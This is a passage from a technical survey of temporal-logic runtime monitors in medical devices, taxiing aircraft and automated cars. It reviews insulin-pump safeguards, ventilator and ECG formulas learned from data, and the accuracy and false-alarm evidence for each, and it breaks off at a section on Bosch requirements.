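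The test used the same controllers and simulators, with a similar set of faults. Without protection, 6,545 of 17,640 runs became dangerous. KnowSafe prevented the danger in 92.8 percent of these. A version that used only rules prevented it in 50.9 percent, close to the 2021 monitor's 54 percent. The gain thus came from combining the rules with prediction and finer doses, not from STL monitoring alone. In the remaining runs glucose left the safe range but never fell below 54 mg/dL, the level at which low glucose becomes severe.

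KnowSafe raised a false alarm in 5.4 percent of the 11,095 harmless runs (about 600), and none of its unnecessary corrections created a new danger. Another learned method, which replaced the controller's dose whenever it differed too much from the method's own, intervened needlessly in 96.9 percent of those runs and caused new dangers in 21.3 percent.

### Patient data and the alarms on real devices

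All the detection and correction figures above come from simulation. *KnowSafe* also used recordings from real patients, but only to test how well the networks predict glucose. The typical prediction error was 6.3 mg/dL on recordings from a six-week clinical trial with 45 people, and 7.7 mg/dL on more than 46,000 days of recordings from users of open-source devices. The team could not test the warnings on these recordings because they contain few dangerous events. It did not test the corrections on patients because it considered that unsafe.

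The simulated false-alarm rates look low, but they may not apply to ordinary use, because every harmless run contained a fault that happened to do no damage. None of them simulated an ordinary night with a working device, a late snack and a patient lying on the sensor, which can distort its readings. The rate in ordinary use could be lower, because the controller has no fault, or higher, because of meals and sensor errors. If the 5.4 percent rate applied, a patient would have a false alarm about one night in 18, which many would probably accept.

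Regulators' records can't settle the question either. *KnowSafe* counts 92 FDA recalls and 2.73 million adverse event reports for these systems over about a decade, and matches each type of simulated fault to actual recalls, which makes the faults plausible. Without the number of users or days of use, the counts don't show how common the faults are. They also don't separate nuisance alarms from injuries. None of the studies measures how often the devices already on sale sound an alarm, so it isn't known how many alarms an STL monitor would add, or whether it could replace some of the existing ones.

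### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers address several of these gaps, one at a time. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator for the total time that a condition holds, which basic STL lacks. Doctors judge glucose control by total time and accept a few low readings, whereas the formula "always at least 70" fails at the first one. The paper's formulas require that over 24 hours, glucose be below 70 for less than 4 percent of the time, above 180 for less than 25 percent, and in between for at least 70 percent. With a reading every 5 minutes, the first limit allows 11 low readings, or 55 minutes. The third formula is redundant, because meeting the first two already leaves more than 71 percent of the time in the target range. The test used 100 simulated traces.

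*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies controllers that learn their dosing policy. Fixed rules often miss the danger of overlapping doses, since each dose can look harmless by itself. The paper's safeguard predicts the glucose curve for each of the controller's preferred doses and penalizes any dose whose curve goes too low or too high. It uses limits stricter than 70 and 180 to allow for prediction errors. This amounts to checking an "always" rule on a predicted trace, so its reliability depends on how accurate the prediction is.

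Patients also forget to tell the device about meals, which the simulated nights of Zhou and colleagues did not include. Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta studied this problem in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026), using recordings of 55 snacks that five patients ate without a bolus. They turned the glucose and insulin signals into images and trained a classifier for each patient, without any temporal logic. These meals would be hard to detect with a formula, because a meal has no signal of its own and appears only in the relation between glucose and insulin. As examples of "no meal", they used the period from 2 to 4.5 hours after the same snacks, so the classifier may partly have learned how long ago the patient ate.

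Quansah and Bonnah, whose monitor ran in a car on public roads, also list a simulated insulin pump among their test cases. None of these papers describes a temporal logic monitor on a patient's pump, in a clinical trial or in a product. Computing power is not the obstacle, since the twelve rules took about a quarter of a millisecond on a desktop computer and the device has 5 minutes between doses. A trial would first have to show that the monitor's corrections are safe when the sensor is wrong, because the 2021 simulations assumed accurate readings. *KnowSafe* began to test this by simulating attacks on the sensor. In those simulations, with a separate program to detect the attacks, its success rate fell from 92.8 to 88.7 percent, and the share of dangerous runs in which glucose still went below 70 rose from 0.7 to 3.5 percent.

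## Assisted ventilation: formulas learned from patient recordings

Researchers working with recordings from intensive care had a program find the whole formula, both its form and its numbers, from breaths already labelled as normal or abnormal. Zhou and colleagues had learned the thresholds in their insulin rules from data but wrote the form of each rule themselves, and Toyota's engineers had supplied the templates that their program filled in.

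### Efforts that the ventilator misses

A mechanical ventilator pumps air into the lungs of a patient who can't breathe well enough alone. In assisted ventilation, the patient starts breaths and the machine responds by delivering air. An ineffective effort is an attempt too weak to trigger that response, so the patient tries to inhale while the machine is still letting air out. Such mismatches between patient and machine, called asynchronies, affect up to 43 percent of ventilated patients, according to *An effective pressure-flow characterization of respiratory asynchronies in mechanical ventilation* (Casagrande, Quintavalle and colleagues, 2020). Earlier studies associate them with longer ventilation, more sedation and higher mortality.

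Staff look for ineffective efforts on the bedside pressure and flow curves. Flow is positive when air goes in and negative when it comes out. In a normal exhalation the outflow starts strong and fades smoothly, and an ineffective effort leaves a small hump in that curve. The hump is easy to miss, and one patient takes about 26,000 breaths a day at the 3.3-second average in Casagrande and colleagues' recordings. A pressure balloon in the esophagus or a catheter that picks up the diaphragm's electrical activity shows efforts more directly, but both are invasive and need careful positioning.

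Experts often disagree too. Three specialists separately sorted 1,000 of these breaths into normal breaths, measurement artefacts and three kinds of asynchrony. All three agreed on only 182, and at least two agreed on 903. A program trained on such labels also learns the labellers' mistakes.

### How the program finds a formula

Bufo, Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues published the first ventilation study in 2014 and called its results preliminary. They took airflow recordings from one patient, with breaths labelled normal or ineffective, and built a statistical model of each kind that could generate as many artificial breaths as needed. A program then looked for the formula that best separated the two kinds, using one search for the formula's structure and another for its numerical values.

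Nenzi, Silvetti and colleagues (2017), in *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data*, returned to the same patient's breaths. The team, which included Bartocci and Bortolussi, dropped the statistical models because they are hard to build, and searched the recordings directly:

1. The program starts with a set of STL formulas with blanks for the numbers. Some are simple, such as "eventually, flow is above k", and others are random.
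2. An optimiser fills in the blanks of each formula. It tries a few values, estimates from their scores where better values might lie, and tries those next.
3. The program keeps the best formulas, with a penalty for length.
4. It makes new formulas by swapping parts between the survivors, or occasionally by changing one part at random, such as "always" to "eventually". It then goes back to step 2.

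To compute the score, the program takes the difference between the average robustness of the two groups of breaths and divides it by the sum of their standard deviations. If the averages are 30 and −10 and both standard deviations are 10, the score is 40/20, or 2. If both standard deviations are 40, the groups overlap heavily and the score falls to 0.5.

People still influence the learned formulas by designing starting formulas for the search. Nenzi and colleagues found that the search can go wrong if all the starting formulas are random, and lecture slides from the University of Trieste list the hand-designed starting set as a limitation of the method.

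### A learned formula for ineffective efforts

One of the formulas that the program found is, with the times converted to seconds:

eventually[0.31, 1.30] (flow ≥ −670 or flow′ ≤ −94)

Flow′ is the rate at which the flow changes. Nenzi and colleagues give no units for either threshold. The formula is true if, at some moment between 0.31 and 1.30 seconds into the recording, the outflow is no stronger than 670 or the flow curve is falling steeply. (Their text gives the limits as 31 and 130 seconds, but the time scale is in hundredths of a second.) The formula describes an ineffective breath, so satisfying it triggers the alarm, which can happen before 1.30 seconds have passed.

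Nenzi and colleagues interpret the formula as describing the hump, an unexpected rise in flow followed by a rapid drop. The formula is looser than that, because either condition alone satisfies it and their order doesn't matter. A normal exhalation that fades past 670 before 1.30 seconds would also trigger it, and a patient who always exhales more gently than that would trigger it with every breath. The program also learned only from exhalations. According to *Automated evaluation of typical patient–ventilator asynchronies based on lung hysteretic responses*, 78 percent of ineffective efforts occur during exhalation, so about a fifth fall outside what the formula was meant to detect.

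The data were 288 breaths from one patient, half of them ineffective. Nenzi and colleagues assume in general that human experts label the training data, but they don't say who labelled these breaths or how well the labellers agreed. They cut every recording to the same length, under two seconds. Ineffective breaths last longer than normal ones, a difference the 2014 study had used, but a monitor can't measure a breath's length until the breath is over.

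The program learned from five sixths of the breaths and classified the remaining sixth, repeating this with a different sixth each time until it had classified every breath. It misclassified 17 percent, with a false-positive rate of 20 percent and a false-negative rate of 14 percent. If "positive" means "ineffective", as the example formula suggests, the monitor would flag about one normal breath in five and miss about one ineffective breath in seven. Elsewhere in the paper, a positive verdict means a good breath. Under that definition, the monitor would flag about one normal breath in seven and miss about one ineffective breath in five.

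Both rates are too high for a bedside alarm. Half the breaths in the test were ineffective, compared with about 13 percent in Casagrande and colleagues' test set. At the lower share, 1,000 breaths would produce about 108 correct alarms and 175 false ones. With the rates swapped, they would produce about 101 correct alarms and 122 false ones.

When Nenzi and colleagues gave up on early detection and used whole breaths, stretched or compressed to the same length, the error fell to 5 percent. They also ran the 2014 method directly on the shortened recordings, where its error was 47 percent, little better than guessing. The 2014 method relied on large numbers of simulated breaths, so this is not a fair measure of that study.

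### Formulas for heart rhythms

Three members of the 2014 team, Bartocci, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, had already tried the approach on heart data in *Learning Temporal Logical Properties Discriminating ECG models of Cardiac Arrhytmias* (2013). They used the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a public collection of electrocardiograms that labels each heartbeat and gives its duration. The most important labels were N, a normal beat, and V, a premature beat that starts in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers.

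They modeled each rhythm statistically and wrote formulas in a logic related to MTL. The basic template was "at some point, this pattern of beats begins and keeps repeating for T seconds". The program tried patterns of two beats, then three if none of those worked, and combined the best ones. It chose the times with the same kind of optimiser that Nenzi and colleagues used. The table gives the share of simulated recordings that satisfied each learned formula.

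| Abnormal rhythm | Learned pattern | Minimum duration | Training patient: abnormal / normal rhythm | Three other patients: abnormal / normal rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigeminy | V and N alternate | 3.8 s | 99.9% / 1.6% | 99% / 6% |
| Trigeminy | One V, then two N | 4.25 s | 99.7% / 0.4% | 99% / 8% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | V after V | 1.25 s | 99.98% / 5% | 99% / 0.05% |

Doctors use these same patterns to define the rhythms, so finding them is a good check on the method, but the program added only the durations to what cardiologists already knew. The results for other patients are less certain than they look, because the paper gives the training patient's number as 233 in one place and 223 in another, and patient 233 is also one of the three "other" patients for bigeminy and tachycardia.

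The team then tested two of the formulas on real sequences of beats from the database. The bigeminy formula held for 95 percent of the 22 bigeminy recordings and 4 percent of the roughly 80 normal ones. The trigeminy formula held for 92 percent of the 49 trigeminy recordings but also for 29 percent of the normal ones. Slow hearts caused these false alarms, because a single premature beat with two normal beats on either side can fill the formula's 4.25-second minimum. Raising the minimum to 7 seconds cut the false alarms to 1.4 percent and still caught 91 percent of the trigeminy. The team chose the new limit after examining the errors, so it needs a test on new recordings.

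The formulas worked on beat labels, not the electrical signal. Bartocci and colleagues note that these labels usually come from pattern-recognition software. In a working monitor, an ordinary classifier would do the harder job of telling V from N, and its mistakes would affect the readable formula's results.

### Readable formulas and ordinary classifiers

The argument for learning formulas is that people can understand them, whereas most classifiers provide no usable reason for their output. The best evidence for this in either study is the trigeminy repair, where the team could explain why the formula failed at slow heart rates and corrected it by changing one number.

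Learned formulas are not always readable. Nenzi and colleagues compared their program with one that builds STL formulas as decision trees. The decision-tree program had a 23 percent error rate on the ventilator data, and its formulas combined about ten "always" and "eventually" parts, which the researchers considered hard to interpret. Their own program kept its formulas short by penalizing length.

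Neither the heart study nor the 2017 ventilation study ran an ordinary classifier on the same recordings, so there is no direct comparison of accuracy. The nearest comparison for ventilation is a method by Casagrande and colleagues that uses no temporal logic. Their team included Umberto Lucangelo, a co-author of the 2014 study. When pressure is plotted against flow, a normal breath traces one large loop, and an ineffective effort adds a small one. Their program finds the small loops and measures features such as area and duration. It then uses logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, to identify which loops are ineffective efforts.

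*Automatic detection of ineffective triggering and double triggering during mechanical ventilation* tested an older program against the pressure measured across the diaphragm, a stricter reference than experts' labels.

| Method | Patients | Ineffective efforts detected | Normal breaths correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned formula, start of each exhalation (Nenzi and colleagues) | 1 | 86% | 80% |
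| Loops and logistic regression, whole breaths (Casagrande and colleagues) | 8 | 90.4% | 99.5% |
| Older algorithm (*Automatic detection of ineffective triggering and double triggering during mechanical ventilation*) | 20 | 91%, including double triggering | 97% |

The first row assumes that "positive" means "ineffective". The rows come from different patients and tasks, and Casagrande and colleagues had several advantages. Their program used pressure as well as flow, they left out the 97 breaths on which no two experts agreed, and their training and test breaths came from the same eight patients. Several members of the team hold a patent on the method, and two have a stake in a company that sells detection software. Even so, nothing here suggests that learning a formula made detection more accurate, and the older algorithm predates the first ventilation formulas.

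Neither formula study asked doctors or nurses whether they understood a formula or would act on its alarm. Readable rules do seem to help when clinicians write them. In *Timing of inspiratory muscle activity detected from airway pressure and flow*, three trained physicians and one resident applied explicit written rules to 4,426 breaths from 16 patients. They detected 99.5 percent of the patients' efforts, with esophageal pressure as the reference, and agreed almost perfectly with one another. One principle behind the method is that outflow fades exponentially when a patient is passive, so a departure from that curve during exhalation suggests an effort or a breath the machine ended too early. The rule compares each breath with its own expected shape rather than with a limit like 670 that fits only one patient.

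Some labels don't require an expert. *A Logic-Based Learning Approach to Explore Diabetes Patient Behaviors* (2019) divides glucose recordings into segments and labels each by the share of time spent in a target range. Its formulas are for exploring how patients behave, which is less risky than triggering alarms, because a wrong formula would mislead an analyst rather than disturb a nurse.

### Detection in ventilators by 2026

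Published tests of learned ventilation formulas go no further than retrospective data from one patient. No published account appears to show one running at a bedside, even in a silent trial. The Trieste group tried to bring a detector to market, but the patent covers the loop method rather than the learned formulas. The University of Trieste's patent sheet, *Apparato e metodo per il controllo dei parametri di una macchina*, gives a filing date of October 2016 and offers the technology to ventilator manufacturers. Bortolussi and Lucangelo are among the inventors. The loop method's published test was also retrospective, although the program ran fast enough for live use.

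Some ventilators now detect the patient's effort themselves. The manufacturer Hamilton Medical says its IntelliSync+ feature analyzes the pressure and flow curves at least 100 times a second for signs that the patient is starting to inhale or is relaxing. The company compares the feature to an expert's eye but doesn't explain its rules. Neurally adjusted ventilatory assist times the support from the diaphragm's electrical activity, so it needs the catheter. Both aim to respond to the patient's effort as it happens, which would prevent ineffective efforts instead of reporting them.

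Evaluating such features still requires people. In the randomized trial *Closed-loop synchronization versus conventional synchronization in spontaneously breathing pediatric patients (CHESTSIPP)*, researchers labelled asynchronies from the curves using the written rules and confirmed them with esophageal pressure. A formula like the one from 2017 would not be enough, because it recognizes only one kind of asynchrony. van de Kamp, Reinders and Hunnekens (2024) require a detector to find every type that occurs in pressure support ventilation, a common assisted mode, using only the noninvasive signals that ventilators already measure.

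Research on learned STL monitors has continued outside medicine. For example, Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues trained theirs on simulated driving in *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2025). The newest hospital proposal, *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (2026), returns to rules written by people. It translates clinical pathways, the standard care plans for a condition, into STL for a monitor on ward robots. One type of rule requires a drug's expected effect to appear within a set window after the patient takes it. The care plan already contains this window, so it doesn't have to be learned from labelled recordings.

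## Aircraft and cars with neural networks: what the monitors could check

The learned ventilator formulas worked on airflow, which the machine measures directly. In some experimental aircraft and cars, a neural network estimates the vehicle's position from camera images, and the steering depends on that estimate. A monitor can read the estimate but has no measurement of the true position to compare it with.

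*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses Boeing's experimental TaxiNet as its case study. From images taken by a camera on a taxiing aircraft, this neural network estimates the cross-track error, which is the distance to the left or right of the centerline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centerline. On a real taxiway, nobody can check whether these estimates are correct, because an aircraft with a trusted measurement of the true values would have little need for the network.

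Engineers can check the aircraft's distance from the centerline in a simulator, which supplies the true position. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes such a test by Boeing and a team from Berkeley. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. For runs that started up to 8 meters off it, the testers relaxed the rule to "eventually[0,10] always (cross-track error ≤ 1.5)", which gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within 1.5 meters and required it to stay there. On a real taxiway, the formula would have to use the network's estimate of the cross-track error. If that estimate were always 3 meters off to one side, the controller would steer the aircraft 3 meters away from the centerline, where the estimate would read zero and the formula would still be satisfied.

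A monitor therefore has to check an observable property that is usually violated when the network is wrong. Kane's team at General Motors similarly had to infer the cruise control's intent from its requests.

### R2U2 on the runway

Yuning He of NASA's Ames Research Center and Johann Schumann, one of R2U2's designers, worked out a detailed example of monitoring a system that keeps a taxiing unmanned aircraft on the runway centerline. The system uses a neural network with the same two outputs as TaxiNet. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) combined R2U2 with SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI), a tool that explores a system by running it many times in simulation. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) extended the design and listed 28 requirements.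 The system's designers supplied two trained versions of the network. All the experiments ran in the X-Plane flight simulator.

R2U2's temporal monitors, described earlier, read the signals once a second. If a requirement fails, a switch can replace the active network with the other one, or with a simpler fallback such as stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator. This design follows ASTM F3269, an industry standard for using a trusted monitor and fallback around a component that nobody can fully verify.

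| What the rule limits | Example | Source of the signals |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates over time | They don't stay frozen for long and don't jump | Network |
| Motion of the aircraft | Near the right edge, the aircraft doesn't point further right for more than 10 seconds | Network |
| Starting point | When tracking begins, the estimated position is close to the defined start | Network and navigation system |
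| Operating conditions | Only between 9:00 and 14:30, only on permitted runways, no thick fog | Clock, aircraft systems, camera image |
| Camera faults | No lasting obstruction in a critical part of the image | Camera image |
| Switching | No frequent switching back and forth between components | Monitor |

Most of the rules about position use the network's estimates. If the aircraft is near the right edge but the network estimates that it is on the centerline, the rule about the right edge doesn't apply and the monitor raises no alarm. Among the printed rules, only the one for the starting point compares the estimated position with another source, and only when tracking begins. He and Schumann added a navigation component such as GPS to improve the monitor, but they don't treat its measurements as verified.

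The rules for choosing between the two networks have the same weakness. Network 1 had a small bias when the aircraft was left of the centerline. Network 2 did better there but was far off when the aircraft was far to the right. The rules therefore select network 2 on the left and network 1 on the right, but the monitor relies on the active network's estimate to determine which side the aircraft is on. If network 2 is active and estimates that the aircraft is 1 meter to the left when it is actually 5 meters to the right, the rule keeps network 2 in control where it is least accurate. He and Schumann write that R2U2 gives an assured result that the newly chosen network performs safely. That can be true only if the estimates behind the choice are roughly right.

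### How simulation set the limits

SYSAI picks a starting position and heading, simulates a run down the runway, and records the outcome. Each run takes about 3 minutes. SYSAI then fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next run, favoring cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Zhou and colleagues also derived their insulin thresholds from simulated failures, but SYSAI searches for the failures itself.

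He and colleagues first varied the maximum cross-track error allowed in a successful run. Almost every run failed with a limit of 30 feet, about half succeeded with 40 feet, and all succeeded with 50 feet. Runs that started left of the centerline did much better than those that started right of it. For their later analyses, they used 40 feet (about 12 meters), which is eight times Boeing's limit for TaxiNet, although starts far from the centerline may explain part of the difference.

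SYSAI also used these runs to produce a region of safe starting points, which R2U2 can approximate with a shape such as an ellipse. In an invented example, the ellipse reaches 20 feet to either side and 10 degrees in heading. A monitor that checked those two limits separately would allow a start at 16 feet and 8 degrees, but one that used the ellipse would reject it because (16/20)² + (8/10)² is 1.28, which is more than 1.

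The time of day mattered as much as the starting point. In the 2022 analysis, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. The network's training images were all taken at 9 a.m. Earlier images are darker, and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow falls on the runway. The 2024 rule allows operation until 2:30 p.m., though the same paper reports that performance drops at 2 p.m. The clock is also a crude substitute for measuring light, because the rule would stop the aircraft on an overcast afternoon without shadows and doesn't account for the season, which changes where the shadow falls at a given hour.

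He and colleagues then simulated dirt on the camera lens as a black square. The square made no difference in many places, but near the horizon and near the front wheel it could make the system fail. Their monitor finds the obstruction with a conventional program, compares its position with SYSAI's map of risky areas, and uses temporal formulas to ignore brief disturbances. They argue that a monitor that reacted to any spot above a certain size would raise many false alarms. In the 2024 version, dirt in an area critical to network 1 triggers a switch to network 2, which performs worse overall but tolerates dirt better. This rule relies on evidence from the image, so it doesn't depend on the network's estimate being right.

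Neither paper reports how many alarms R2U2 raised or how many were false. He and Schumann tolerate short, infrequent failures of the rules because "otherwise, too many false alarms occur", but they give no rate. Nearly all the thresholds in their list appear only as symbols, so nobody outside the project can estimate the rate. The success rates are for the taxiing system, so they show where it needs a monitor but not how well the monitor works.

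At least one printed formula would cause false alarms. He and colleagues intend it to report a heading error above 10 degrees that lasts more than 10 seconds:

always ((|heading error| > 10) until[0,9] (|heading error| ≤ 8))

The formula can allow a heading error of 15 degrees for several seconds, but it fails as soon as the error reads 9 degrees, because 9 degrees satisfies neither side of "until". The left side therefore matters here, although it was redundant in the battery rule for NASA's Swift aircraft, which has the same form.

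### Five levels of rules for autonomous aircraft

The NASA list mixes rules about a camera, a network and a whole aircraft. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, by Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, proposes sorting such rules into levels. The team included DLR researchers and developers of RTLola and R2U2. They took the lowest three levels from existing aviation standards, which divide an aircraft into items and systems, and added levels for the mission and the operation above them.

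| Level | Rule that a temporal monitor can check | Rule that needs more than temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Item (one element, such as a sensor) | The laser scanner delivers a value every second | The one-second average altitude changes by at most 5 meters from second to second |
| System (related items with one function) | The change in velocity over a second matches the summed acceleration readings | Each landing site the perception software finds is tracked for 3 seconds before it counts as an alternative |
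| Aircraft (several systems) | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within 1 second | Average noise within a kilometer of houses stays below 50 decibels |
| Mission (the task) | The aircraft reaches waypoint A, then B, then G | There is always a path to an alternative landing site within 200 meters |
| Operation (the limits on any mission) | The aircraft lands within 30 seconds of an emergency helicopter entering the airspace | There is always an emergency landing site within a kilometer |

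A temporal monitor can check some rules at each of the five levels if other software prepares its inputs. At the system level, that software must add up the accelerations, and at the operation level it must detect the helicopter. The rules in the last column need running averages, a separate timer for every object, or a map. Engineers can write the averages and timers in RTLola, and the team uses a spatial logic for the maps.

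In the scheme of Schirmer and colleagues, a network that estimates position belongs at the system level, but none of the examples at that level requires its output to be correct. They treat the network as a black box and recommend comparing its output with trusted sensors and other parts of the aircraft. NASA's rule against jumps in the estimated position would also belong at the system level, the rule about the runway's edge at the aircraft level, and the rule on permitted hours at the operation level. A higher-level rule can detect a problem without identifying the component that caused it, but may do so only after the aircraft has begun to drift.

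No online monitor can check a temporal rule such as "always eventually a". The rule requires a to recur forever, so no finite stretch of flight can confirm or refute it. The same form appears in a formula that a program learned from simulated driving.

### Learned warnings for two driving tasks

Engineers chose the observable stand-ins used with the taxiing aircraft, whereas Nesterini and colleagues had a program search for them. They first labelled simulated drives as safe or unsafe using a rule about true distances, which only a simulator can supply. The program then searched for STL formulas over signals the car could observe, such as the number of black pixels in the camera image. It received each drive without the last 100 simulation steps, so that the formula had to predict a violation rather than detect one.

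In the first task, a car follows a black lead car and steers using a vision component that dark objects on the road can mislead. A drive is safe if the distance to the lead car always stays between 5 and 15 (the paper gives no unit). In the other task, a car must change lanes before touching three traffic cones in front of a broken-down vehicle. It starts changing lanes when the estimated distance to the cones falls below 15 meters.

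Each task had 2,000 drives for learning and 400 for testing. About 15 percent of the drives were unsafe in the following task and 5 percent in the cone task. The program learned ten formulas, each from a different set of 200 drives. To combine them, the monitor either added up their robustness values and predicted danger if the total was negative, or used the verdict of the formula whose robustness was furthest from zero. Nesterini and colleagues compared these with three existing methods: a majority vote among decision trees, a program that builds STL formulas as decision trees, and one that tries out STL formulas in turn. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were right, and recall is the share of unsafe drives that got an alarm.

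| Method | Following: accuracy / precision / recall | Cones: accuracy / precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ten STL formulas, summed robustness | 95% / 95% / 77% | 93% / 81% / 96% |
| Ten STL formulas, largest robustness | 95% / 95% / 77% | 92% / 71% / 87% |
| Vote among decision trees | 83% / 0 / 0 | 94% / 100% / 4% |
| STL formulas as decision trees | 83% / 0 / 0 | 94% / 0 / 0 |
| STL formulas tried in turn | 80% / 12% / 3% | 94% / 33% / 4% |

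In the following task, the new monitors detected 53 of the 69 unsafe test drives on average, with about three false alarms. Accuracy is a poor measure here because, in the cone task, the method that learned the formula "true", which can never raise an alarm, was more accurate than either of the new monitors.

The cone results were also more uneven than their averages show. With about 24 unsafe drives in the test, a precision of 81 percent means five or six false alarms. But an accuracy of 93 percent means about 28 mistakes, nearly all of them false alarms, since the monitor missed only about one unsafe drive. Most likely, one or two of the ten repeated trainings produced a monitor with very many false alarms.

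The older methods failed mainly because they minimized the share of misclassified drives, which a program can keep low by calling every drive safe. The new search heavily penalizes any program that misclassifies more than 70 percent of either group. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the penalty than for STL. An ordinary classifier with a similar penalty would have been a closer comparison, but the study didn't include one.

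Two of the learned formulas show what the program had found. One says that at some moment from step 321 onwards, the number of black pixels falls below 38 and stays there. The other is longer, but Nesterini and colleagues simplify it to:

always eventually (size of the second-largest detected box ≥ 373.9)

A detected box is the frame that the car's object detector draws around a cone. If the second-largest box is still small near the end, the car probably hasn't recognized the cones yet.

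On a finished recording, both formulas reduce to a check of the last image (for the first one, if the recording is long enough). In the study, the last image was always the one 100 steps before the end of the drive. In a moving car, the end of the drive isn't known in advance, so the monitor would have to check every new image. It could then raise an alarm whenever the cones were still far away, because their boxes would be small. The test judged each drive only once, at a favorable moment, so its false-alarm rates don't apply to continuous use.

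The warning time is also uncertain because the study gives it in simulation steps, not seconds. In the cone task, prediction was perfect with 50 steps of warning instead of 100, which Nesterini and colleagues take as a sign that 50 steps may be too late to avoid a crash. All the data came from simulation with noise-free sensors.

### Monitoring a whole driving system

A monitor can also check the decisions of a complete driving system without examining the network inside it. *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) gives three rules in linear temporal logic for a car approaching a light. The rules compare the car's distance to the stop line with the shortest distance in which it can stop safely and the longest from which it can still cross on amber. If the light turns amber when the car is too close to stop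 safely but too far away to get through, the monitor triggers emergency braking.

The researchers ran 100 simulated approaches to a red light at target speeds of 30, 50 and 70 km/h. The car broke no traffic-light rule, and the monitor reacted within 40 to 65 milliseconds. These runs provide less evidence about the decision on amber, which was the reason for building the monitor. The researchers also used manual control to emulate an autonomous driving system.

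The monitor itself uses a neural network, the object detector YOLOv5, to find traffic lights. In 27 further runs, each at a different distance, it found every relevant light within 76 meters and none beyond. A car braking gently at 2.5 m/s² needs about 76 meters to stop from 70 km/h, so this range leaves no margin at that speed. Within 25 meters, the monitor also treated one or two lights for other lanes as relevant, and three or four below 10 meters. A red light for another lane could therefore make it stop a car that was correctly driving through on green.

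The code also differs from the formulas. One formula requires gentle braking when the distance to the line exactly equals the stopping distance, but the code uses an inequality with a margin, so the simulations did not test the formula as printed.

Awaad, Elged and colleagues, in *Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Platforms Using Digital Twin Simulation*, monitored a real driving system, Baidu's open-source Apollo, in the CARLA driving simulator. Their rules covered the safe distance to the car ahead, the speed limit and collisions. A normal run of 135 seconds produced no violations. When the team altered Apollo's code to double the speed limit, the monitor reported 227 violations in 120 seconds. Each failed check counted as a separate violation. The monitor checked the speed about 54 times a second in the normal run, and at that rate 227 violations amount to about 4 seconds of speeding.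 In two other runs, a single collision produced many violations for the same reason. The simulator supplied the distance and the speed limit, so these runs did not test how perception errors affect the monitor.

Other recent work on driving systems is also limited to simulation. *FixDrive* (2025) checks simulated drives against the traffic laws of China and Singapore, written in a language based on STL. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) compares logs of simulated drives with a formally verified model of the steering controller in Autoware, another open-source driving system. The paper leaves intervention during a drive to future work.

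### Which faults each stand-in catches

| Stand-in | Faults it catches | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency over time | Frozen output, sudden jumps, oscillation | A steady bias or a slow drift |
| Agreement between sensors | A steady bias, if it exceeds the other sensor's error | Small errors, and errors that affect both sensors |
| Limits on operating conditions | Predictable failures in darkness, fog, shadow or with a dirty lens | Errors on ordinary images, and conditions nobody tested |
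| Limits on the vehicle's motion | Any error that leads to a dangerous movement, whatever its cause | Errors that haven't affected the vehicle yet, and all errors if the motion data come from the network |

The network with the constant 3-meter error would pass a consistency rule because its estimates are smooth. The weather and light may also be perfect, and the aircraft rolls straight ahead at a normal speed, so only an independent position measurement would reveal that it is off the centerline. Ordinary GPS can be wrong by a few meters, so a monitor that used it would need a tolerance too wide to enforce Boeing's 1.5-meter limit. It could still detect an aircraft about to leave the runway.

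The order changes when the aircraft's own shadow causes the network's errors. A rule limiting the hours of operation prevents the problem before the aircraft moves, while a consistency rule helps only if the shadow makes the estimates jump. Checking the estimates against another sensor works unless that sensor is a second camera that picks up the same shadow.

Consistency rules are the easiest to check because they need only the network's output, but they also flag correct behavior. For example, when a car picks up a new target, the true distance to the target jumps, as it did in the General Motors logs.

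These gaps are a reason to combine several stand-ins. The aerospace supplier Collins Aerospace did this in a demonstration, also with a taxiing aircraft. The company's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) lists monitors for the network's outputs and for the state of the aircraft, such as its position on the runway. The monitors use conventional algorithms that engineers can verify. They were meant to keep the aircraft on the pavement without too many unnecessary stops, and Cofer reports in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the system stayed safe despite defects in the network. The slides also question whether engineers can build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network itself. A distance check on trusted navigation data is easier to verify, but a traffic-light monitor with its own neural detector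 is not.

Researchers are also trying to use the network's own uncertainty as a signal. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a landing network that outputs an estimate together with its likely error, which a fault detector could compare with a limit. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) presents a monitor that predicts the robustness of STL formulas about the past directly from camera images. It includes a statistical bound on the prediction error, which held on recorded driving data from the robotaxi company Waymo. Such a bound normally assumes that new images resemble the ones used to calibrate it. A monitor calibrated on morning images would have no guarantee in the afternoon, when the taxiing network failed.

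## Engineers writing and reading the formulas: measured effort and errors

Nearly every case so far has involved mistakes in formulas, including the taxiing rule that fails at 9 degrees and the landing rule that can never fail. There is less public evidence about the people who write and read these formulas than about the machines. Bosch and Volvo have described what made their requirements hard to formalize, and a few experiments have tested whether people can tell what a formula allows.

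### Three classes of requirement at Bosch

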